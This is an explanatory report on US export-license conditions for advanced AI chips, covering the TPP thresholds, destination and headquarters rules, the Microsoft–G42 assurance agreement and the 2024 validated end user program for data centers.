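# Security conditions on licensed exports of frontier AI chips

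## How US export licenses for AI chips carry conditions

The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many foreign data centers can get these chips only with the US government's permission, which can carry conditions. The conditions may cover who owns and runs the site, what other equipment it contains, who rents its computing power, how the operator protects the AI models stored there, and how US officials verify compliance.

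The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for AI chips and grants the licenses. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern civilian goods that also have military uses. AI chips fall into this category because the same processor can rank products for an online shop or run the calculations behind a missile design.

### Licenses, exceptions and approved recipients

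A license covers the specific goods, parties and use that the exporter described in its application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review it, and any of them can recommend approval with conditions. Under BIS's *Part 750*, which covers application processing in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the government has 90 days to decide or send the case to the President, though this period can be paused while the applicant considers proposed conditions. A hardware license specifies a quantity and a dollar value and generally lasts four years.

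A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the shipment meets criteria that BIS publishes in the EAR. The exporter is as responsible for complying with the exception's terms as it would be for those of a license, according to an archived BIS guidance page, *Exporter's Responsibility*. Some exceptions involve considerable supervision. In October 2023, BIS created one for certain less capable chips. According to a legal summary on Mondaq (2023), an exporter using it to ship to China had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the exception applied or the shipment needed a license.

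BIS can also approve a company in advance through its validated end user program. The company may then receive listed goods without a separate license for each shipment, as long as it keeps to the terms of its approval.

License conditions are hard to study from outside because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not publish most of them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) notes that a statute requires the agency to withhold certain licensing information unless releasing it serves the national interest. The public record therefore consists largely of general rules and what companies and governments choose to disclose about their own deals.

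### Which chips the rules cover

The present controls began in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. BIS required a license for exports of the most powerful chips to China and adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse applications by default.

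To decide which chips were powerful enough, BIS needed a single number. The measure that it now calls total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works on:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation**

Bit length is the number of binary digits in a number. A chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so two similar chips could look very different if their makers advertised speeds in different formats. Multiplying speed by bit length puts the formats on one scale. BIS gave two ways to reach the 2022 threshold of 4,800: 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8), or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). If a chip's score varies by format, the highest score counts. BIS disregards the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

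The EAR's instructions to license applicants, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, define aggregate TPP as the sum of the individual chips' scores. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for example, uses a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 data center chips. That implies roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, which is more than three times the 2022 threshold and is the score of a processor that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A fixed TPP limit allows fewer chips as they get faster. A processor capable of 5,000 trillion such operations a second would score 40,000, so 300 of them would reach the 12,000,000 threshold.

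The 2022 definition had a weakness. It covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so a processor with all the computing power and a slower connection fell outside. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, because a buyer could otherwise assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. A second legal summary on Mondaq (2023) sets out the resulting thresholds, which define two classes of chip:

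| Classification in the EAR | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that score under 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers fall outside both classes. A separate classification, 4A090, covers computers that contain the listed chips, and related entries ending in ".z" cover products that would otherwise be classified elsewhere in the regulations. The conditions apply to chips and servers under all these entries, the "covered chips."

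### Destination and headquarters

In 2022 the license requirement for these chips targeted China. A year later BIS extended it to three lists of countries in the EAR, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in the more favored groups A:5 or A:6. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The other two lists added countries where US companies do a lot of ordinary business, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Vietnam and Egypt.

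BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, but adopted a presumption of approval for the other destinations. A data center operator in Riyadh could expect to get its chips, but only after the US government had reviewed the deal and had an opportunity to set terms. Conditions matter most under a presumption of approval, because BIS usually grants no license to attach them to when denial is the default, and it has no application to review when no license is required.

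If license requirements depended only on destination, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in an unlisted country, so BIS also applies a headquarters test. Since the 2023 rule took effect, covered chips have needed a license anywhere in the world if they are for a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a license to buy the chips, while a German-owned firm in the same city does not. The test also applies to chips made outside the United States, because it operates through BIS's foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign-made goods that derive from US technology or software.

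The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have replaced these country groups with a worldwide license requirement, but BIS never enforced it. When BIS formally rescinded the framework in November 2026, it restored the license requirements for the three country groups, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in those five countries without a license if their suppliers file monthly reports.

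### The risks behind the conditions

The oldest worry is diversion, the movement of chips to a person or place that the license does not allow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the controls in 2023 partly because it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or access restricted items over the preceding year. It gave a similar reason for adding the five countries in 2026, describing them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Conditions against diversion tie the hardware to a named site, forbid resale and require records that an inspector can check against the installed hardware.

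Remote use is harder to see because the chips don't move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it. For years BIS advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer, so the service fell outside the EAR. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for" restricted-country companies, partly to stop them from training AI models on servers abroad, but it did not expressly mention rented computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects that omission to the growth of data centers in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies could apparently rent chips they could not lawfully buy. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered such arrangements.

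A license condition can avoid that argument. BIS can let an exporter send specific chips to a specific site only if the operator screens its customers, and it does not need general authority over cloud services to do so. It did something close to this in January 2026, ten months before the rule on remote access, when it opened the way for some chip sales to China. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips over a network.

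Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can be stolen even if every chip stays in place. Whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training. A foreign data center that serves customers with a leading US model will normally hold a copy of its weights, and an inspector can't tell from counting chips whether someone has stolen them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but the agency removed that control along with the rest of the framework. Security terms for the site can still require an operator to protect the weights.

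Know-how can also leak through people and equipment. An engineer might learn how a US company builds and runs a large cluster of chips and then change employers, a joint venture partner might sit in on design meetings, or a supplier's technicians might maintain network switches near the servers. The 2022 license requirement did not cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national without shipping it abroad. Under the ordinary licensing rules, a license to release technology to a company also covers that company's regular foreign employees at the approved site, unless a condition excludes nationals of specified countries. If BIS wants tighter limits on who works around the chips, it has to add them as license conditions.

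### How a condition binds, and what follows a breach

Every license the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued since December 2014 contains a standard statement that it authorizes only the items, uses and parties in the application. An exporter licensed to supply three end users therefore cannot add a fourth, even if no condition forbids it. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) explain that this wording made many stock conditions redundant, including bans on military use, on resale, and on access by nationals of embargoed countries.

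The conditions that remain tend to address gaps in the application or the reviewing departments' objections to a deal. BIS warns applicants that vague phrases such as "including but not limited to" lead to delay and extra restrictions. BIS may also add a "rider" to a license, which is explanatory text. Unlike a condition, a rider creates no duty of its own, but an exporter who has received one can hardly claim not to know what it explains.

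Conditions on a data center may restrict who owns it, for instance by excluding investors from restricted countries, or require a particular company to operate it. They can also cover the building, the equipment installed beside the chips, the staff, the customers and the customers' work. Other conditions apply to shipments rather than the recipient. The January 2026 terms for China cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of the volume sold to US customers, and they require an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

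The exporter holds the license and is responsible for meeting its conditions, except those directed at other parties. With AI chips, such parties matter because a foreign operator's staff usually control physical access, the network and the customer list. The exporter must send those parties their conditions in writing and, if the license requires it, obtain written acknowledgment. When BIS would otherwise reject an application, it can ask the State Department to seek the host government's assurance about how the goods will be used. BIS may also check a recipient before deciding, and if the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

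Breaking a condition violates the EAR and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, stop a shipment, and order goods in transit to be returned or unloaded. A false or misleading statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. People convicted under certain statutes can be barred for up to ten years from applying for licenses. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule. It has threatened to add foreign companies that take part in the evasion to the Entity List, its register of parties subject to special export restrictions.

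These powers are strongest before delivery. Revoking a license stops further shipments but does not remove chips already delivered abroad, so an operator that has all the hardware it wants has less to lose than one still waiting for most of its order.

Under Part 750, a license's conditions also stop applying to exporters and foreign recipients once the same goods qualify for a license exception or no longer need a license. Those parties remain liable for earlier violations and must follow whatever rules then apply. If BIS relaxes controls on a country, it can therefore release data centers there from promises they made to get their chips.

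## Microsoft, G42 and the 2024 assurance agreement

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In consultation with the US and UAE governments, the companies also negotiated and signed a binding agreement on how they would protect US technology. This was the first prominent case in which security conditions were developed for a single operator. Microsoft has published summaries of the agreement, but most of what is publicly known about its specific terms comes from interviews and anonymous sources.

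### Why G42 worried Washington

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, describes the company as essentially the "execution arm" of the country's AI strategy, and argues that US officials therefore could not realistically attack the whole enterprise.

G42 also had many Chinese partners. It had ties to Huawei, the telecom and computing company that the United States has blacklisted. It worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on virus detection during the pandemic and later on a program to sequence Emiratis' genomes. Its investment arm held an estimated $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati cyberintelligence and hacking firm, and had made a deal with Huawei in that role.

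US officials feared that Huawei equipment could give Chinese intelligence access to networks that also carried US technology. They also worried about G42's customers. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* gives the example of G42 selling Microsoft's AI services to companies that China had set up in the region. Removing Chinese equipment would not prevent such a sale, so any agreement also had to cover who G42's customers were.

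In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. According to the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reports that G42 denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry.

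A more serious allegation emerged after the deal, in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, which China then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye summarized the report, and The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) quoted G42 calling the claims "false and defamatory". The allegation rests on unnamed sources. Even if true, it would not show that G42 broke its promises to Microsoft, because the events predate the agreement.

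### What G42 removed and sold

G42 began cutting ties with China before Microsoft invested. In 2023, it reached an understanding with BIS to reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). In December 2023, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2023). In February 2024, the company announced that its investment arm had sold all its holdings in China.

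*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the best outside account of the hardware removal. Its four authors traveled to the UAE in late 2024 with a group of researchers, and the UAE government paid some of the group's travel costs. A G42 representative told them that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, which would be more than Microsoft invested. Another G42 representative admitted that a lot of the hardware had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said that their own staff had watched workers strip out and discard Huawei equipment. Microsoft's account is better evidence than G42's word alone, though Microsoft is an investor in G42.

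The divestment is more doubtful. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The CSIS analysis concluded that this looked more like a reorganization than a divestment. The transfer may have ended the financial interest of G42's managers in Chinese companies, but it did little to separate those companies from Sheikh Tahnoun, the official who chairs G42.

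G42's promises also did not bind other Emirati companies. In February 2024, the state-owned telecom company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei that covered e&'s data centers and other infrastructure. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company that develops Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the other 60 percent. CSIS found no public evidence that settled whether e&'s work with Huawei could affect US-operated sites.

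*The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the Biden administration nevertheless saw the removal of Huawei as a success in itself.

### Who was bound, and to what

The companies called their contract the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but no government was a party to it. Microsoft (2024) described it as an agreement "between G42 and Microsoft". Nellis (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad*, a Reuters article based on interviews with Microsoft executives, that each company had to give security assurances to its own government. The United States and the UAE signed no accord on the technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said only that her department had received extensive briefings and was comfortable with the agreement.

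In November 2025, Microsoft published a fuller summary in a blog post on its UAE investments. The table compares the company's two public descriptions with the terms Reuters and The New York Times reported in 2024.

| Subject | Microsoft's published description | Terms reported in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Both companies meet or exceed US standards | G42 must determine who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it |
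| Security | Both companies meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity and physical security | G42 stops using Huawei telecom equipment |
| Technology transfer | Both companies comply with US and international trade law | G42 follows US rules as they change, and seeks permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries |
| Acceptable use | Both companies meet standards for data protection and "responsible AI" | G42 may not use the technology for surveillance |
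| Enforcement | The agreement is "binding" | Microsoft can audit G42's use of its technology, impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London |

The published wording is hard to turn into specific duties. In May 2024, for instance, US regulators had proposed but not adopted a customer-screening rule for cloud companies, and no regulation yet restricted the export of AI models. A promise to meet US standards on those subjects therefore depended on the companies' private contract, or on rules the US government might adopt later.

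Microsoft had not settled how to protect model weights. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that operators could not encrypt weights while a model was running and that promising methods for doing so were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", in which Microsoft would physically separate the part of a data center that held the chips and weights and restrict who could enter it. This would make it harder for employees or visitors to reach the servers, but it does not address attacks over the network.

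Microsoft could enforce the contract through arbitration in London, which let it avoid the UAE's courts and, by its own account, seize G42's assets in many countries. The US government had no comparable role under the reported terms, although it could refuse export licenses. When Reuters asked how Raimondo would approve the deal's next steps, Smith called the provisions "informal".

This arrangement gave Microsoft mixed incentives. It owned a stake in G42, Smith was joining G42's board, and G42 was moving its systems onto Microsoft's cloud, so a heavy penalty would have hurt Microsoft's investment. But Microsoft needed the Commerce Department's permission for every shipment of advanced chips to the UAE, and overlooking a breach could have led the department to deny it future licenses.

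The agreement also relied on Microsoft's ability to keep the technology safe. Smith told The New York Times that the United States naturally wanted "a trusted US company" to guard it. A month earlier, a US government review board had sharply criticized Microsoft over a breach in which Chinese hackers obtained senior officials' data.

### Objections in Congress

Members of Congress complained most about secrecy. At the announcement, Raimondo had said that the agreement did not authorize the transfer of AI models or GPUs. In the deal's initial phase, G42 would use computing power in Microsoft's UAE data center and sell Microsoft services that ran on it. In May, Smith confirmed that a second phase could involve exporting advanced chips and model weights. The two statements were compatible because the second phase would need separate approval, but lawmakers had now learned that the initial investment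 might lead to the exports Raimondo had said the agreement did not authorize.

A Republican aide on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Commerce officials had called the deal purely commercial, whereas Microsoft had called it Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's "brainchild". *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) reports the aide's remarks, along with a complaint from Senator Marco Rubio that the department was pushing companies into deals that might endanger national security. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to review every license that Commerce granted under the deal.

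Commerce replied that its authority over the deal covered only export controls and that several departments would review any future license. When the aide suggested that Raimondo had already promised G42 approval for chips, a Commerce staffer called this "incorrect". Microsoft said that later stages would include extensive protections agreed with the government. G42 did not respond to those questions, but G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi told Reuters that the company had made a strategic decision to work with US partners and understood that it would have to follow US rules.

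McCaul and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher on the China committee, wrote to the White House on 10 July 2024. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they argued that the second phase needed much stronger safeguards than the first. They noted that the UAE's president had recently visited Beijing and reportedly discussed AI cooperation. They asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole US intelligence community, to examine G42's Chinese ties before any technology went to the company. They wanted the council to consider research and engineering knowledge as well as hardware.

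*US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI* (Alper and Bing, 2024) reported Microsoft's answer that it was working closely with the government and that national security would remain a priority. The White House said it had kept lawmakers informed, and G42 did not comment. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and had changed it in response. The consultation may have improved the terms, but it did not let people outside the talks see G42's obligations or check whether it met them.

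Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the China committee, welcomed the deal and said he had "complete confidence" in the administration's checks. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Intelligence Committee, supported such deals in principle if they were structured to protect US intellectual property. After Biden left office, minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee raised G42's links to Huawei and BGI again in a report on the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE.

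### The licenses that followed

The US government approved a license for advanced chips at a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE in September 2024, according to one source in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Two other sources said the main conditions required Microsoft to keep out personnel from the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, anyone on the Entity List, and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. Microsoft also could not let the site or its chips be used to train models for people from D:5 countries.

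These conditions overlap with the private agreement, but BIS decides whether to act if Microsoft breaks them, whereas Microsoft decides whether to act if G42 breaks its contract. The reported training ban also covers customers from Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries, while the contract term described to Reuters concerned Chinese companies.

Neither account mentions a ban on customers from those countries running models trained by someone else. That matters because, according to CSIS, Microsoft planned to use the UAE sites mainly to run models.

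G42 documents seen by CSIS listed further license requirements, including inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to notify BIS of noncompliance. The company said it had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Semafor reported in September 2024 that G42 barred Chinese nationals from working at its data centers and kept the computing systems physically separate from equipment such as cameras and cooling. G42 also monitored computing loads for patterns that might indicate a customer was training a very large model. Such monitoring could help enforce a training ban, since a customer's paperwork may not show what the customer is running.

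CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The security they saw was consistent with ordinary commercial practice, although they could not fully verify the controls. They doubted that ordinary practice was enough, because commercial data centers mostly guard against privacy breaches and cybercrime, and a state intelligence service is a far more capable attacker. A G42 executive told them that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules. He wanted Washington to standardize its requirements and apply them to companies everywhere.

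In a November 2025 post, Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. It said the Trump administration had authorized the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, in the form of newer GB300 chips. The September approval was nearly three times as large as the earlier accumulation, and together they come to 81,900 A100-equivalents.

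The A100 is an old chip, so these totals overstate the number of processors involved. An H100 has roughly three times the TPP of an A100. If Microsoft converted its figures on that basis, 81,900 A100s would equal about 26,000 H100s. CSIS estimated that the three data centers G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft could hold nearly 100,000 H100s. Even the larger approval therefore left most of that planned capacity dependent on future licenses, which still gave Microsoft a strong reason to comply.

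Microsoft attributed the earlier licenses partly to its "substantial work" on their cybersecurity and national security conditions. It described the safeguards behind the September 2025 approval as "updated and stringent", but its post does not list them or explain what changed. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a senior Microsoft executive credited work on cybersecurity and physical security, and predicted that other US companies and possibly G42 would also receive licenses. Smith said that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE, secures US export licenses*. G42 obtained its own chip license that same month.

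## The validated end user program for data centers, October 2024

On 2 October 2024, BIS extended its validated end user (VEU) program to data centers. Under the program, BIS approves recipients in advance. It had previously covered only companies in China and India. The security terms Microsoft and G42 negotiated applied to a single partnership, whereas many other data center operators could apply to join the VEU program.

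### The older program in China and India

The VEU program dates from June 2007, according to BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). Its members were mainly manufacturers. BIS's list in the Federal Register (2024) included chipmakers, suppliers of chipmaking equipment, a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin and General Electric's engineering centers in Bangalore. Each entry listed the goods the company could receive and the addresses where it could receive them. The Boeing plant, for example, could receive certain machine tools only if they were accurate to no better than 13 microns. Companies in China could use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India could also use them for military purposes.

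Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean companies that make memory chips in China, later obtained far broader approvals. The October 2022 controls put some of the equipment for their plants under new license requirements. BIS first gave both companies a waiver, then moved the permission into the VEU program in October 2023 after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The new entries covered anything under the EAR that the plants needed to make memory chips, except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns.

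### Who could apply, and for what

The data center version was open to operators in any country where covered chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, which include China. A site in Saudi Arabia, the UAE or Vietnam could therefore qualify. An approval could cover chips and other controlled goods that the data center needed, but not military equipment or items that BIS controls for missile technology reasons.

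An operator could apply for itself, or a supplier could apply on its behalf. A rejected operator could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

### The application file

Applicants had to describe the operator's ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures, and ties to governments and militaries. They also had to list the goods they wanted and their technical specifications, explain why the data center needed them, and give the address of each site.

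Applicants had to list the data center's current and potential customers, unless a law or similarly exceptional obstacle prevented it. US officials had worried that G42 would resell Microsoft's services to Chinese companies, and a customer list would let them look for such buyers before any chips shipped. But a cloud company that lets customers sign up online can't easily list its potential customers, and BIS did not explain how likely a company had to be to become a customer before the applicant had to list it.

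The operator also had to disclose business or corporate ties to anyone on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a similar BIS list for military users. In the rule's preamble, BIS also asked about ties to parties on Treasury and State Department sanctions lists, but the regulation itself omits those lists.

For each site, the application had to cover physical security and "logical" security, meaning controls on access through software and networks. BIS gave round-the-clock monitoring and monitoring by an outside company as examples. The operator had to explain which employees could enter the data center or log in to its systems, and submit plans for vetting staff, keeping activity logs and responding to incidents. A cloud provider also had to describe how it managed customers' identities and access.

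Applicants had to describe the site's network architecture and identify its service providers. This could reveal, for example, that a telecom company that used Huawei equipment connected the data center to outside networks.

BIS described the supply chain plan differently in the preamble and the regulation. The preamble calls for a plan to exclude "prohibited" technology and vendors, while the regulation calls for one that keeps all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. Read literally, the regulation rules out a Chinese-made power supply as well as a Huawei network switch. That requirement would be much harder to meet than the preamble's, because so many ordinary electronic parts come from China.

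The file also had to include a technology control plan stating how much computing power each use required. If an operator wrote that a bank needed 200 chips to detect fraud, and the bank later used 2,000, officials would have a reason to ask what it was running. BIS did not specify a unit for these estimates or how precise they had to be.

BIS mostly told applicants which subjects to address without setting a minimum level of security. It referred to "relevant" NIST standards but didn't name them, and it didn't write a detailed security standard for approved data centers until January 2025.

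Someone with authority to bind the operator had to sign a statement promising to follow the program's rules and admit US officials for on-site reviews. The operator also had to report any material change promptly, even while its application was pending.

### The committee and the host government

The End-User Review Committee decides who joins the VEU program. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, when appropriate, other agencies. For a data center, the committee would consider the operator's record on export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent both diversion of the chips and misuse of their computing power. It could also decide to inspect the site before approving it.

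The committee would also examine the host country, including its export controls and its support for the international agreements that coordinate them. BIS wrote in the preamble that an applicant's national government would "need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. Microsoft and G42 had signed their agreement without either government as a party. Under the new program, even an operator with excellent security could have to wait for its government to negotiate with Washington.

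It is less clear that BIS needs those assurances to approve an operator. The regulation does not list them among the committee's criteria, and BIS's press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) says the program "may include" them.

If the committee approved an operator, BIS would send it a letter listing the goods it could receive and the conditions it had to meet. BIS would also add the operator's name and locations to the public list in the EAR. That list has no column for conditions, so outsiders would learn which sites BIS had approved but not necessarily the conditions.

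### Conditions in the approval letter

BIS intended to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case. It gave these examples of what an operator might have to do:

- implement physical and logical security requirements;
- deny access to people who work for entities or countries "of concern";
- deny access to anyone who works for, or on behalf of, a party on the Entity List;
- let US officials inspect the site to check that it was meeting its conditions;
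- refrain from providing computing power above prohibited thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

The restrictions on people resemble those that sources described for Microsoft's September 2024 license in the UAE. That license reportedly banned training models for people from D:5 countries, whereas the limit on computing power would let an operator serve some of those customers below a threshold but would also cover uses other than training. BIS did not give a figure for the threshold or define "of concern" in the rule, so an applicant could not tell in advance which customers it might have to limit.

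### Reports and transfers

Before the first shipment, the supplier had to get the operator's written certification that it would comply. The supplier also had to notify the operator in writing of what it shipped under the program, so both companies had a record of the goods.

The operator had to report to BIS twice a year, by 15 July for the first half of the year and by 15 January for the second. Each report had to cover the chips and other approved goods in its inventory, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each current customer was doing with it. The older program required annual reports only from companies that re-exported goods to the recipients, not from the recipients themselves.

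An inspector could compare the inventory with the machines on site, and BIS could compare reported use with the technology control plan. But the operator would compile the reports, and a problem could go unnoticed for the six months between them. The rule required the reports to list "current" customers, which left some doubt about whether they had to include customers that came and went between reports.

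Companies in the older program could transfer approved goods within a country, but a data center operator could transfer them only between its own approved sites (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). An operator with approved sites in Riyadh and Jeddah could move servers between them, but could not use the program to sell old servers to another company in Riyadh, even one that BIS had also approved. Sending servers abroad also required specific permission.

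The operator had to use the chips at its "own facility". The older program also allowed use at any facility over which a company showed "effective control", but BIS left that phrase out of the data center provisions. BIS did not say whether a leased building counted as the operator's own, which would have mattered to many operators because cloud companies often rent space from specialist developers.

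### How approval can be lost

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke VEU status in whole or in part. It removed some companies from the program in December 2024 through a rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In 2025, it withdrew the approvals it had broadened for the South Korean chipmakers two years earlier.

On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that it would remove three plants from the validated end user program: Samsung's in Xi'an, SK hynix's in Wuxi, and one in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. The End-User Review Committee made the decision, and BIS adopted it without inviting public comment. The BIS notice gives no reason and does not accuse the companies of breaking a condition. According to Export Compliance Daily, the agency called the program a loophole when announcing the change. The companies apparently lost their status because US policy had changed.

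The removals took effect on 31 December 2025, about four months after the announcement. From then on, the plants' suppliers and parent companies needed licenses to send them controlled goods, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) accused the United States of acting out of selfishness and using export controls as a tool.

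A data center operator would have faced the same legal risk, but the effect would have depended on how far construction had progressed. A finished data center can keep running the chips it has, whereas a chip plant needs a steady supply of parts. Four months' notice might have given an operator time to bring forward its remaining deliveries, if its suppliers had enough stock.

### One vetting or many licenses

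BIS argued that operators would meet the program's requirements "up front", after which US companies could ship under one general authorization instead of multiple licenses. BIS estimated that removing the three South Korean plants from the program would lead to 1,000 more license applications a year, or more than 300 per plant, which gives some idea of how many applications the program could avoid for data centers.

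A data center would probably save much less than a chip plant, which buys many kinds of specialized tools and parts from many suppliers. A data center may buy most of its controlled equipment in a few large orders, and one license can already cover a large quantity of chips over four years. The program would have most helped operators that bought from several suppliers or expanded in stages, because they would not have needed a new license for each supplier or order.

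In return, the operator had to disclose its customers, network design and security plans to several US government departments, and persuade its own government to get involved. BIS expected only ten applications under the rule. It estimated the paperwork using an existing figure of 29.4 minutes per license submission, which can't be realistic for an application of this kind.

The program would also have added a lot of work for the departments on the committee, which already reviewed ordinary chip licenses. They would have had to assess detailed security plans and host-government assurances, and BIS would have had to check two reports a year from every approved operator. Ten applications might have been manageable, but a much larger number could have caused the delays the program was supposed to avoid. For a site that expected only one or two large orders, an ordinary license with similar conditions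 might have been less work for everyone.

Advance approval also gives officials less control. Each new license application lets them reconsider a recipient before more chips leave the United States. Under the VEU program, they would have to notice a problem in a report or inspection and act before the next shipment.

### Whether BIS approved any data centers

BIS appears never to have approved a data center under the October 2024 rule. It promised to name approved sites in the EAR, but the list it published with the rule contained only companies in the older program. There is no public sign that it added a data center later. Microsoft obtained ordinary licenses for the UAE in September 2025, and the Commerce Department announced in November that it had authorized chip exports to G42.

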